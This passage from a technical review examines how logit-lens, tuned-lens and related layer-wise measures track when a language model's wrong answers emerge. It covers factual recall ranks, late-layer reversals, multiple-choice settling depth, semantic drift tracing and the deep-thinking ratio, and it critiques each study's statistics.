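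These accuracies are hard to judge because the paper doesn't give the share of wrong outputs in the test data. If 80% of outputs were wrong, a classifier that always chose "wrong" would be 80% accurate. The curves run to the last layer, so they include the probability of the model's actual output, and the paper doesn't test how accurate a classifier would be with that probability alone. The researchers also shuffled the curves before setting 20% aside for testing, so prompts about the same fact could be in both the training and test data.

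### Where the true answer ranks when the output is wrong

In nearly a third of the failures, the right answer's token led the list at the best layer and then lost its place. For the rest, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model mostly never retrieved the fact. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, made this distinction the basis of their study. They gave three models tens of thousands of fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as "The capital city of France is", and recorded the best rank that the true answer reached at any layer:

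best rank = min over ℓ of rank_ℓ(true answer)

Yu and colleagues computed this rank by applying the logit lens to the multilayer perceptron's output at the last token of the subject ("France" in the example), whereas an ordinary candidate trajectory uses the residual stream at the position where the model answers. The rank therefore shows whether the model retrieved the answer along with other facts about the subject, not whether the answer was ever close to becoming the next token.

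A fact counted as retrieved if the answer's best rank was in the top 1% of the vocabulary, which means the top 320 tokens for Llama-2 and the top 502 for the other two models.

| | Llama-2 (7B) | Pythia (6.9B) | GPT-J (6B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Errors where the true answer never reached the top 1% | 22% | 30% | 67% |
| Errors where it did | 78% | 70% | 33% |

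For nearly all correctly answered prompts, the correct answer ranked in the top 1% of candidate tokens at some layer. The same was true of most prompts that Llama-2 and Pythia answered incorrectly, so Yu and colleagues attribute those errors to a later failure to select the right answer from the facts retrieved. They attribute most of GPT-J's errors to missing knowledge.

The threshold is generous, however. If a token's rank were random and independent in each of 32 layers, it would reach the top 1% at least once about 28% of the time (1 − 0.99³²). For GPT-J's 28 layers, the chance is about 25%, not far below the 33% in the table. Ranks in real layers aren't independent, which lowers these chances, but some answers counted as retrieved probably reached the top 1% by chance.

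Another experiment further supports the division. Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's embeddings and checked whether the model then preferred the true answer to its own wrong one. The noise left the preference unchanged 86% of the time when the model had apparently not retrieved the fact, but only 45% of the time when it apparently had. Yu and colleagues also describe the model as less certain of its final answer when it hasn't retrieved the fact, but their table gives those errors a slightly lower average output entropy (4.54 compared with 4.76), which indicates slightly more certainty.

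### Correct predictions that later layers overturn

A correct answer can also lead in the middle layers and then lose to a wrong answer suggested by the prompt. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, produced such reversals deliberately. They gave models up to 40 labeled examples of a classification task, followed by a new item to classify. In some prompts, every example was mislabeled in a consistent way. For instance, in a toy version of the task, the examples label every vegetable as a sport, and the model then has to classify "beet".

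"Overthinking the Truth" uses the logit lens to find which label each layer prefers, in 11 models and on 14 text-classification datasets. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples in the prompt had correct or incorrect labels. At a certain depth, which the paper calls the critical layer, accuracy began to rise with correct labels and fall with incorrect ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

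Stopping before the later layers therefore made the model more accurate when the examples were false. The table compares full models with models cut off after the given layer. The accuracies are averaged over the 14 datasets and adjusted for a model's general preference for some labels over others.

| Model and last layer kept | False examples, full model | False examples, cut off | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, cut off |
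|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, layer 30 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J, layer 16 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX, layer 32 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

In GPT-J, the later layers must have replaced a correct label with a wrong one on at least 10% of items, and on more if they also corrected some wrong labels. The effect in GPT-NeoX is smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points. But Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at an earlier layer also helped in their other models. In Llama2-7B, layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 datasets.

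They traced much of the effect in GPT-J to attention. Removing only the attention heads in the later layers raised accuracy with false examples to 47.6%, almost as much as removing the layers entirely. Removing only the multilayer perceptrons raised it to 38.0%. They used the toy task to find five heads that attend to the labels of earlier items in the same class as the new one. Switching off these heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by an average of 39% on the 14 real datasets, while switching off five random heads barely helped.

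This is strong evidence that a model can replace a correct middle-layer prediction with a wrong one copied from its prompt, but it doesn't show that most errors arise this way. When the examples in the prompt were correct, GPT-J was still wrong about a third of the time, and cutting off its later layers made it slightly less accurate. The cause of a reversal may also depend on the task. In Jiang and colleagues' factual questions, the components that pushed the right answer down near the final layer were mainly multilayer perceptrons.

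### Multiple-choice answers rise at the same layers

The main counter-evidence comes from Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*. They gave five models questions from 11 multiple-choice datasets and used the tuned lens to track the probabilities of the answer labels across layers, normalized over the labels alone. They assumed the model was more likely to lack the necessary knowledge when it answered incorrectly, and averaged the trajectories for correct and incorrect answers separately.

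In every model, the average probability of the chosen label rose abruptly at the same layers whether the answer was correct or wrong. After the rise, it stayed somewhat lower for wrong answers. The distributions of settling layers for the two groups also peaked at the same depths.

Kim and colleagues tested whether wrong answers settled later within each dataset by correlating each question's settling layer with whether the model got it wrong. A positive correlation means that wrong answers settled later. Some datasets came in several versions, such as with and without a supporting passage, so there were 17 correlations per model and 85 in total. This table summarises the values they report.

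| Model | Median correlation | Highest | Above 0.300 | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.287 | 0.480 | 8 of 17 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.255 | 0.363 | 5 of 17 | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.188 | 0.408 | 1 of 17 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.274 | 0.484 | 5 of 17 | 1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.269 | 0.464 | 8 of 17 | 2 |

The totals in the paper's text differ somewhat from those in its table. According to the text, 80% of the correlations are below 0.300 and 97% are above zero. In the table, 27 of the 85 correlations exceed 0.300 and four are negative, so 68% are below 0.300 and 95% are above zero. Three of the four negative values come from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

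The correlations are weak but not negligible, with a median of about 0.25 over all 85. If half of a model's answers were wrong and the settling layers followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.25 would mean that a random error settled later than a random correct answer about 64% of the time. For the highest correlation, 0.484, the figure would be about 78%. Settling depth could therefore help detect errors on some datasets, but a detector based on it alone would misclassify many answers.

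The gap between correct and wrong answers also tended to be larger on datasets where the model did better. Kim and colleagues measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The gap grew with kappa in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct (both p < 0.05). The trend in Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), and the two larger models showed no significant trend. Kim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to process uncertain questions differently as they become more competent.

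Lucky guesses could produce the same trend without any such learning. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, and that the answers it knows always settle two layers earlier than its guesses. When its accuracy is 40%, half of its correct answers are lucky guesses, so correct answers settle one layer earlier than wrong ones on average. When its accuracy is 85%, one correct answer in 17 is a guess, and the gap grows to about 1.9 layers, even though the difference between known answers and guesses is still two layers. Kim and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would also account for small gaps on hard datasets, where many of the correct answers may be luck.

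### Wrong answers that begin with function words

Function words tend to become the leading candidate at earlier layers than content words, so a difference in word type can look like a difference between correct and wrong outputs. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Backward Lens*, a study of gradients, the signals that change a model's weights during training. They tested GPT-2 models and Llama2-7B on prompts from CounterFact, the dataset that Jiang and colleagues adapted. The models got about 84% of the prompts wrong, and most of the wrong outputs were words such as "a", "is" and "the", which aren't false statements about the subject and could even start a correct sentence.

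Katz and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the rank of the output token in the vectors entering each multilayer perceptron. When the model answered correctly, the rank changed gradually over the first half of the layers. When it answered wrongly, usually with a function word, the rank seemed constant from the early layers on.

Jiang and colleagues reworded their prompts so that the model would give the answer immediately, which should have reduced the problem. But when they sorted about 200 wrong outputs by hand, only 109 named a wrong person, place or thing. Another 38 expressed uncertainty and 57 were irrelevant. In the Barrow example, the token whose curve represents the wrong output is "not". Jiang and colleagues also removed outputs with negation terms from the correct group, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising the curve of "not".

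The average curves could mislead in the same way. Suppose the uncertain and irrelevant outputs, 47% of the sample, all began with a common word that already had a probability of 0.3 in an early layer. The average for wrong outputs in that layer would be 0.14 even if every wrong name still had a probability of zero.

The conflict between the two lenses fits this explanation. Gupta and colleagues found that common words lead in the early layers under the tuned lens but not under the logit lens. If many of the wrong outputs in Jiang and colleagues' data began with common words, the tuned lens would tend to show those outputs early and the logit lens would tend to show them late, as happened in their results. Jiang and colleagues don't separate wrong names from other errors in their curves, so it is unclear how much of the difference would remain if only wrong names were counted.

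Newer work confirms that word type matters. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures a signal from a span of middle layers in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The signal is high for names, numbers and other factual tokens, and close to zero for function words. False tokens also produce more abnormal spikes than true ones, but a comparison that mixes word types could confuse the effect of falsehood with the effect of word type. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) compares how well the right answer can be decoded in the middle layers with its final rank. It notes that the unembedding itself can favour common tokens.

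Researchers can limit the problem by restricting the words they compare. Yu and colleagues counted only capitalised tokens as answers, so "a" could never be a model's wrong answer. As a result, the token they analysed was sometimes not the one the model would have produced. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) instead pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect continuation, each a single token, and feeds both to the model. This makes the comparison closely matched, but it shows how a model processes an answer it is given rather than how it arrives at its own.

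### Why the results conflict

Option letters, unlike names, could hide a difference between right and wrong answers. The letter B has nothing to do with a question until the model connects it to the text of option B. If the model makes this connection at about the same layer for every question, B will rise among the candidate tokens at that layer whether or not option B is correct.

Figures from Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal support this, although they did not separate correct answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-4B got 59 of 100 graduate-level SuperGPQA questions wrong. Across all 100, the average rank of the option it eventually chose improved from 2.22 to 1.05 at layer 25. With that average, at most five questions had a different option in first place, so at least 54 of the 59 wrong answers already ranked first there. The wrong answers therefore rose along with the right ones, as in Kim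 and colleagues' data, but here the ranks came from the logit lens.

Halawi and colleagues found a related effect on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative. When the prompt contained false examples, the middle layers predicted the right label better than chance if the labels were "Positive" and "Negative", but not if they were "A" and "B". A model may therefore have information about the right answer well before a lens can detect it in the answer letters.

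The choice of lens doesn't explain the conflict by itself. Jiang and colleagues used the tuned lens and found that wrong outputs appeared earlier than correct ones, while Kim and colleagues used the same lens and found that wrong outputs settled slightly later. The two measures aren't identical, since a token can have a noticeable probability long before it settles in first place.

Whether the model knows the answer may matter more. Jiang and colleagues studied facts that the model could recall when the prompt was worded differently. Kim and colleagues grouped all wrong answers together and say that future work should examine errors on known facts. But a single right answer is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model guessing at random among the seven continents on four prompts would be right at least once 46% of the time. The "known" facts may therefore include some that the model only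 guessed.

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) offers a more controlled case, with 73 sound clips that a model identified correctly from the audio but wrongly from its own written caption, because the caption left out the decisive detail. For 59% of these clips, the wrong concept had become dominant within the first 20% of the layers, about where correct answers first emerge, and the model usually didn't revise it later. This agrees with Kim and colleagues even though the study tracked concepts instead of option letters, so the letters can't be the whole explanation. A model that lacks the necessary information may settle on a plausible wrong answer as early as on a right one.

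Averages could also hide differences between individual answers. A mean probability of 0.5 at some layer could come from answers that are all at 0.5, or from an even mix of answers at 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues' correlations partly address this because they use each question's settling layer, and they are still mostly weak. But the correlations measure only when an answer settles. Jiang and colleagues' classifier could also use how high the probability rose, and Kim and colleagues found that wrong answers stayed lower after the jump. A similar classifier might therefore detect errors in multiple-choice answers too, even though wrong answers rise at the same layers as correct ones. If the difference in probability lasts to the final layer, it would be visible in the model's output without any lens.

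## Embedding similarity among candidates as a sign of semantic drift

Some researchers think many wrong answers result from semantic drift, in which a model's internal state starts near the right meaning and moves, layer by layer, toward a related but wrong one. If so, the candidate tokens should move too, and the similarity between their embeddings could show how far. The most direct test would measure the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the leading tokens in successive layers and check whether it differs between correct and wrong answers. No published study appears to have done this. The closest studies compare hidden states with tokens, link candidates by something other than their embeddings, or compare tokens at different positions in a text.

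### How Distributional Semantics Tracing works

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of semantic drift. One of its prompts describes a concert where the speaker sees a bass, then asks whether the bass is a fish. The open model Olmo 2 answers yes. The paper's method, DST, aims to find the layers where the fish meaning of "bass" displaced the instrument meaning.

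DST builds a network of concepts for each layer, which takes four steps in the first version of the paper. Causal path tracing finds the components that matter most to the output. Patching the hidden states at those components' layers then measures how far the model's representation has drifted. A third technique links the states back to the words in the prompt that triggered the error. The last step combines the results into the network, where each node is a concept and the weight of each link shows how strongly one concept supports another.

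A later revision uses a shorter procedure. It decodes every layer into tokens, keeps the top K concepts, then corrupts tokens in the prompt and uses the effects to link concepts by influence. Bhatia and colleagues motivate their method by noting that related words lie close together in embedding space, but they don't compute the links from the cosine similarity between candidates' embeddings.

The first version of the paper summarises a network in one number, the Distributional Semantics Strength (DSS):

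DSS = (total strength of the correct paths) / (total strength of all active paths)

Suppose the prompt is about a river bank. If the paths that support "river" have a total strength of 6 and those that support "money" have a total of 2, the DSS is 6/8, or 0.75. If the total for "money" rises to 9, the DSS falls to 6/15, or 0.4. Every active path counts as either correct or spurious, so the DSS is below 0.5 exactly when the spurious paths have a greater total strength than the correct ones.

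Bhatia and colleagues use the score to mark three layers. At the prediction onset, the correct meaning starts to weaken as a competitor emerges. At the semantic inversion point, the competitor overtakes it. At the commitment layer, the correct meaning has collapsed and the competitor's strength has stabilised. In their river-bank example, which uses a Qwen 3 model, "money" begins to compete with "river" at layer 15. The revised paper puts the inversion at layer 23 and the commitment at layer 27, but the first version put the commitment at layer 28.

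The commitment layer, which Bhatia and colleagues call a point of no return, may simply be the end of the network. Qwen3-0.6B, the Qwen model in their main tests, has 28 layers. If the example uses that model, layer 28 is the last one, or layer 27 if the count starts from 0. An error cannot be reversed once no layers remain. To show that it becomes irreversible earlier, a researcher would have to restore the river meaning at some later layer and find that the answer stays wrong.

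The revised version measures drift with a Contextual Alignment Score (CAS), which compares a layer's hidden state with token directions. This is closer to the logit lens than to comparing candidates with each other. A hidden state can move away from "river" and toward "money" whether or not the two words have similar embeddings.

### What the correlation with errors shows

The main quantitative result is a correlation of −0.863 between the DSS and the hallucination rate, so errors are more frequent when the correct meaning is weaker. The revised paper gives the same figure for the CAS at the last layer, using four models with 135 million to 1 billion parameters and 750 examples per model. This correlation accounts for about three quarters of the variation in error rates.

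However, both scores require someone to specify the intended meaning in advance. A researcher who writes a prompt about a river bank can label "money" as the wrong sense, but a system answering a new question has no such label. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the method can detect errors without supervision.

Using the last layer makes the result weaker still as evidence of drift. For a yes-or-no question, consider a much simpler score based on the model's output probabilities:

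p(right answer) / (p(right answer) + p(wrong answer))

If the model picks the more probable answer, this ratio is above 0.5 whenever the model is right and below 0.5 whenever it is wrong. The ratio separates errors from correct answers perfectly, but only because it is calculated using the right answer and the model's output. A last-layer score that also depends on the intended meaning should correlate strongly with errors even if nothing unusual happened in earlier layers. Evidence of early drift would have to come from a layer before the inversion point, and the score would have to improve error prediction when added to final-layer confidence, which can be computed without knowing the right answer.

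The first version describes the correlation as one between a model's average DSS and its hallucination rate, which would make each data point a model. Such a correlation could exist even if, within each model, the scores were the same for right and wrong answers. For example, one model could average 0.7 and get 20% of questions wrong, while another averages 0.4 and gets 50% wrong. If the correlation used only four model averages, a value at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 14% of the time, assuming normally distributed data.

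Bhatia and colleagues also tested whether DST explains a model's behaviour more faithfully than other methods. On Racing Thoughts, a benchmark of errors in using context, DST scored 0.71 on average, compared with 0.59 for causal path tracing, the next-best single method, and 0.49 for the logit lens. With Gemma2-9B on HALoGEN, a broader hallucination benchmark, DST scored 0.79 and the next-best method scored 0.59.

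These scores depend on an unusual definition of faithfulness. One part checks whether an explanation cites the prompt tokens that most influence the output. Another checks whether the explanation's logic leads to the correct conclusion, but a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should lead to that wrong answer. The main text reports a 0.92 correlation between the metric and human judgments. According to the appendix, that figure comes from five language models that rated 100 explanations, and the human check was small and informal.

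Bhatia and colleagues suggest that drift arises when a fast pathway based on word associations overpowers a slower one that uses the context. In another of their examples, "Elon" and "tech" lead a model to Elon Musk when the question is about the less famous Elon Ganor. They call this explanation a testable hypothesis and acknowledge that they have not isolated the two pathways causally.

### A network built from similar tokens

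Hu built a network in which tokens with similar input embeddings are neighbours. No similarity cutoff is correct in principle, so for each of six open models Hu found the cutoff at which tokens have one neighbour on average, then worked slightly below it, where the average is between 1.4 and 2.6. At this lower cutoff, most tokens that have neighbours belong to small clusters, and the largest cluster holds only 2–13% of the vocabulary.

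Hu then tested whether consecutive tokens in a model's output tend to be neighbours. Each of six models continued nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning or films, and Hu measured the share of consecutive token pairs that were neighbours, excluding immediate repeats. The share ranged from 0.07% in gpt-oss-20B to 9.1% in Qwen3-8B. In five of the models, it was lower than for the same tokens in shuffled order. In Qwen3-8B, it was higher than the shuffled share of 8.4% because two runs kept repeating lists of film titles.

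Consecutive tokens in a model's output therefore aren't usually similar, as expected, since fluent text alternates between function words, punctuation and content words. We can infer little from this about candidates at successive layers, which are predictions for the same position in the text and so are more likely to be alternatives to each other.

The shuffled comparison would be useful for candidates, though. Two tokens from the same text were about 400 times as likely to be neighbours as two random vocabulary tokens in gpt-oss-20B, and 1,900 to 4,900 times as likely in the other models, partly because texts reuse the same punctuation. Candidates for one position also share a context, so successive leaders would probably be more similar than random tokens even without orderly drift. A fairer baseline would shuffle the same leaders and recompute the cosines between successive ones. Higher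 cosines in the real order would suggest that the candidates move gradually through related meanings.

### Whether the network is related to settling depth

In the six models Hu studied, the share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. The entropy of the candidates fell earlier, around the middle of the network, so probability was already concentrated on a few tokens before the final one took a lasting lead.

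The paper offers little evidence that the similarity network influences when tokens settle. Rotating Qwen3-8B's input embeddings to break most of the links had no detectable effect on settling depth. But a small rotation can break a link while barely changing the similarity, as it would if the cutoff were 0.30 and a pair's cosine fell from 0.31 to 0.29. The experiment is therefore evidence against a role for links at the cutoff used, but not against every role for similarity. Hu also left the output matrix unchanged, and that matrix is used to rank the candidates.

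Tokens can settle at quite different depths in models with almost the same embedding geometry. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B trained further on reasoning written by a larger model. This training barely changed the input embeddings, which have an average cosine similarity of 0.988 with the originals. Yet more than half of the distilled model's tokens settled in the top quarter of the layers, compared with 33% for the original.

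Part of that difference may come from repetition. In one run of 2,048 tokens, the original model fell into a loop and used only 45 distinct tokens, while the distilled model used 311. Tokens in a loop are easy to predict, so they may settle early.

Hu did not check whether the generated texts were correct, so the study can't show whether similarity or settling depth differs between right and wrong answers. With the candidate lists saved at every layer, Hu could also have checked whether successive leading candidates were neighbours in the network, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

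### Cosine with the next token in GPT-2

Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, separated correct outputs from incorrect ones. They gave GPT-2 XL the beginnings of 330 English idioms and had it predict the last word. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity of the hidden state at the end of the prompt to the embedding of the token the model eventually predicted, and to the embedding of the idiom's actual last word. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, so it doesn't matter which of the two is used for the comparison.

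The cosine similarity between the state and the likely next token rose over the layers. Brothers and colleagues plot the medians and spread for correct and incorrect outputs in an appendix, but they don't report how well the cosine distinguishes the two groups. Because the cosine compares a state with a token, it also doesn't show whether the candidates at different layers resembled one another.

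The paper's AUROC of 0.92 for detecting errors comes from a different measure, the predicted token's cross-entropy at the last layer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that token. The average was 0.43 for correct outputs and 1.91 for incorrect ones, which correspond to probabilities of about 65% and 15%. A similarity measure would have to beat this baseline. Brothers and colleagues note that cross-entropy fails when a model is confidently wrong, which is when a signal from the earlier layers would be most useful.

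Their appendix lists the leading token after every layer for the five outputs with the lowest cross-entropy and the five with the highest. The table shows five of these trajectories and the layer at which each token first led.

| Start of idiom | Leading tokens | Expected word | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| every cloud has a silver | silver (1), coin (2), ware (3), medal (5), fish (6), lining (23) | lining | Correct |
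| pie in the | same (1), midst (10), pudding (21), mouth (25), pie (29), sky (38) | sky | Correct |
| never | quite (1), thing (7), theless (8), forget (43), comma (47), mind (48) | mind | Correct |
| on the | same (1), occasion (10), basis (20), verge (22), nose (48) | record | Incorrect |
| green | grass (1), est (2), ish (3), tea (9), eyed (37), peas (41), hyphen (47), comma (48) | light | Incorrect |

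In the examples from Brothers and colleagues, a large change in meaning seems to be a poor sign of error, though they did not calculate cosines between the tokens. After "pie in the", the leading candidate changed from "pudding" to "mouth" to "pie", then to the unrelated but correct "sky". After "never", it changed from a comma to the correct "mind" at the last layer. After "on the", it changed from "verge" to "nose", also at the last layer. "On the nose" is also an idiom, and it counts as an error only because the dataset's answer was "on the record".

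These are extreme cases from a small dataset, and idioms are unusual because their last word often has little to do with the literal meaning of the other words. Still, a detector that flagged dissimilar leading tokens in successive layers would have flagged "pie in the sky".

### Similarity within an answer

*Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers* (2020) examined a model that answers questions by selecting a span of words from a passage. It measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the tokens in the selected span, rather than between the embeddings of candidate tokens. In layers 5 and 6, this similarity was significantly higher on average for correct answers than for wrong ones across the datasets tested. The paper concludes that wrong predictions start to go wrong at layer 4.

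The tokens in that comparison belong to one answer. In a correct span such as "New York City", the states of the three tokens may become more alike as the model recognises them as one name. Candidate tokens are competing answers, so high similarity between them means something different. The measure also requires an answer of at least two tokens. The difference may not be a sign of drift, because correct spans may contain more names and fewer stray words, which alone could raise their similarity.

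The driftance value in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* flags a layer when the latest change in the candidates' probabilities strongly reverses the previous one. It doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it isn't a substitute for embedding similarity either.

### Which errors similarity could reveal

Embedding similarity seems most likely to help with errors involving ambiguous words, like those in Bhatia and colleagues' main examples. If a list changes from "river", "water" and "shore" to "money", "loan" and "account", the average cosine between the old list and the new one could show the move between two distinct groups of words, even if no token appeared in both lists.

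Even here, the result would depend on which tokens the lens returns. Each token has only one embedding, whatever the context, so if "bank" leads at every layer, the cosine between successive leaders is always 1, even if the model has switched from one sense to the other. Many of these prompts also call for a yes or no answer. The cosine between "No" and "Yes" is the same whether the question is about a bass or a bank, so it doesn't indicate which concept prevailed.

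Many factual errors would be harder to detect this way. The cosine similarity may stay high when the leading candidate switches from one city to another, as in the Canberra example, and a wrong date or quantity may differ from the right one by a single, very similar token. Low similarity between successive leading candidates may indicate a change of topic or word sense, but many wrong answers involve neither.

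## Settling depth and layer agreement in step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning models write out a solution before they answer, sometimes using tens of thousands of tokens. Each token has its own candidate trajectory, but most tokens are routine words and symbols, and the answer comes only at the end. To judge a whole solution, researchers either use the trajectory of the answer token alone or average a measure over every token. The best-known method that uses the answer token rates a solution higher when the layers agree early, while the best-known averaging method rates it higher when tokens settle late.

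### Agreement among the layers at the answer

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, took the first approach. They gave four open models true-or-false questions about text passages, coin flips and chains of logic, and had the models reason in writing before answering. At the answer token, they used the logit lens to find which answer each layer preferred, and counted how many layers agreed with the last one:

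internal consistency = (number of layers before the last that prefer the final answer) / (L − 1)

If the top answers at a small model's five layers are false, true, false, true and true, the final answer is true. Two of the four earlier layers agree with it, so the internal consistency is 0.5. The settling layer is 4. The agreement at layer 2 raises the internal consistency but doesn't affect the settling layer.

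A layer biased toward one answer would distort the count. In Llama-2-7B, the second-to-last layer gave "True" a probability above 90% on one of the logic datasets, whatever the question. That layer would agree with every "True" answer and no "False" one. Xie and colleagues therefore balanced each layer's predictions between the two answers before counting. This suits their datasets, which have equal numbers of true and false answers, but real questions may not be evenly split.

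Solutions that ended in a wrong answer had lower internal consistency on average. Written reasoning also lowered consistency, although it generally made the models more accurate. A low score is therefore a warning sign only when compared with the scores of other written solutions.

### What the weighting adds to a vote

A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many solutions to the same question and choose the most frequent answer. Xie and colleagues weighted each solution's vote by its internal consistency. If three solutions reach "True" with scores of 0.55 each and two reach "False" with scores of 0.875 each, "False" wins 1.75 to 1.65.

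Real scores seldom differ enough to overturn a clear majority. On one logic puzzle, Mistral-7B's most consistent solution scored 0.875 and was right, while its least consistent scored 0.656 and was wrong. If the model produced 40 solutions, and every right one scored 0.875 and every wrong one 0.656, the right answer would need 18 votes to win with votes weighted by score, instead of 21 without weighting.

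The table shows average accuracy over the four datasets, with 40 solutions per question for each kind of vote. The confidence column uses the gap between the probabilities of the top two answer tokens at the final layer.

| Model | One greedy solution | Plain vote | Vote using final-layer confidence | Vote weighted by internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6% | 61.8% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
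| Llama-2-13B | 67.9% | 68.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2% | 74.6% | 74.9% | 76.1% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.8% | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.6% |

Internal consistency improved on a plain vote by 0.6 to 1.7 points. Xie and colleagues report improvements of 1.8% to 4.9%, but those figures match the gain over a single greedy solution, and much of that gain comes from voting. The advantage over final-layer confidence was 0.2 to 1.2 points, and it mostly disappeared when the prompts broke each problem into simpler sub-problems. With those prompts, final-layer confidence did slightly better in three of the four models.

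Xie and colleagues also learned a separate weight for each layer from 500 held-out examples per dataset. This raised the gain over a plain vote to between 1.5 and 2.3 points with ordinary written reasoning. Weights learned on one logic dataset worked almost as well on the other three, so the useful layers seem similar across tasks. The confidence baseline had no comparable tuning.

### How the deep-thinking ratio works

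Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, instead measured every token in a solution. They reasoned that a token whose prediction keeps changing in the late layers takes more computation than one that settles early, and that the share of late-settling tokens might indicate how much effort a solution takes.

For each token, they used the logit lens to decode every layer and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that layer's distribution and the final one. The settling depth is the first layer where the divergence is at or below a threshold g:

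settling depth = min{ ℓ : JSD(p_ℓ, p_L) ≤ g }

Chen and colleagues set g to 0.5, halfway along the scale from 0 to 1 bit. If the final layer gives one token nearly all the probability, an earlier layer meets this threshold once it gives that token about 30%. The settling layer, by contrast, depends only on the top token. A prediction can therefore count as settled by their definition while a different token still leads with 40%, or as unsettled when the final layer's token already leads a nearly flat list with 20%.

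A deep-thinking token is one that settles in roughly the last 15% of the layers, and the deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a solution:

deep-thinking ratio = (tokens with settling depth ≥ ⌈0.85 L⌉) / (all tokens)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. In a 36-layer model, 0.85 × 36 is 30.6, which rounds up to 31, so tokens count if they settle at layer 31 or later. For example, an invented solution, "So the sum is 8 + 5 = 13.", has ten tokens.

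| Token | So | the | sum | is | 8 | + | 5 | = | 13 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling depth | 29 | 9 | 27 | 11 | 32 | 20 | 34 | 14 | 35 | 18 |

The three numbers settle at layer 31 or later, so the ratio is 3/10. The pattern follows one that Chen and colleagues plotted for an answer from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. In that answer, words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while results after "+" and "=" settled late.

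Chen and colleagues' definition of settling depth ignores later reversals, although they describe it as strict. Suppose the divergence for "sum" falls to 0.45 at layer 27, rises to 0.6 at layer 30, then drops to 0.3 at layer 32 and stays there. The token's settling depth is still 27. A rule that required the divergence to stay low would give 32, and the ratio would rise to 0.4.

### The ratio and accuracy

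Chen and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B at three reasoning levels each, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models wrote 25 solutions to each question.

For each combination of model setting and benchmark, Chen and colleagues sorted the solutions by deep-thinking ratio into five equal groups and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. They did the same with solution length and with several measures of final-layer confidence, each averaged over a solution's tokens. Self-certainty, the best of these confidence measures, is how far the output distribution is from giving every token the same probability.

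| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy | Positive correlations, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 | 30 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 | 29 |
| Shorter length | 0.594 | 29 |
| Low entropy | 0.571 | 28 |
| Log probability | 0.527 | 27 |
| Low perplexity | 0.219 | 22 |

The deep-thinking ratio had the highest average correlation, but it beat self-certainty and shorter length in only 20 of the 32 combinations each. All three cases where longer solutions did better came from gpt-oss-120B at its low reasoning level. Without that setting, shorter length has the higher average correlation, 0.75 compared with 0.68 for the ratio. Leaving out a setting after seeing the results isn't a fair test, but it shows how much the ratio's lead over length depends on that setting.

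Correlations over five groups also look stronger than the underlying relationship. If accuracy rose from 60% to 64% in even steps, the correlation could be 1.0, although the ratio would barely help distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. Twelve of the 32 correlations exceed about 0.88, the threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level with five points, assuming normally distributed data.

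The correlation also depends on how change across layers is measured. When Chen and colleagues replaced the divergence with the cosine between each layer's hidden state and the final one, the correlation for gpt-oss-120B at its medium level fell from 0.869 to 0.633 on AIME 2025 and from 0.895 to 0.172 on HMMT 2025. In this model, the decoded distributions were therefore more informative than the direction of the hidden state.

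Chen and colleagues also varied the threshold and the depth cutoff for gpt-oss-20B on GPQA-Diamond. The relationship with accuracy was flatter at a threshold of 0.25 but stayed positive across depth cutoffs from 0.8 to 0.95. Under their formula, lowering the depth cutoff can only raise the ratio or leave it unchanged, because more layers then count as late, although they write that it reduces the ratio.

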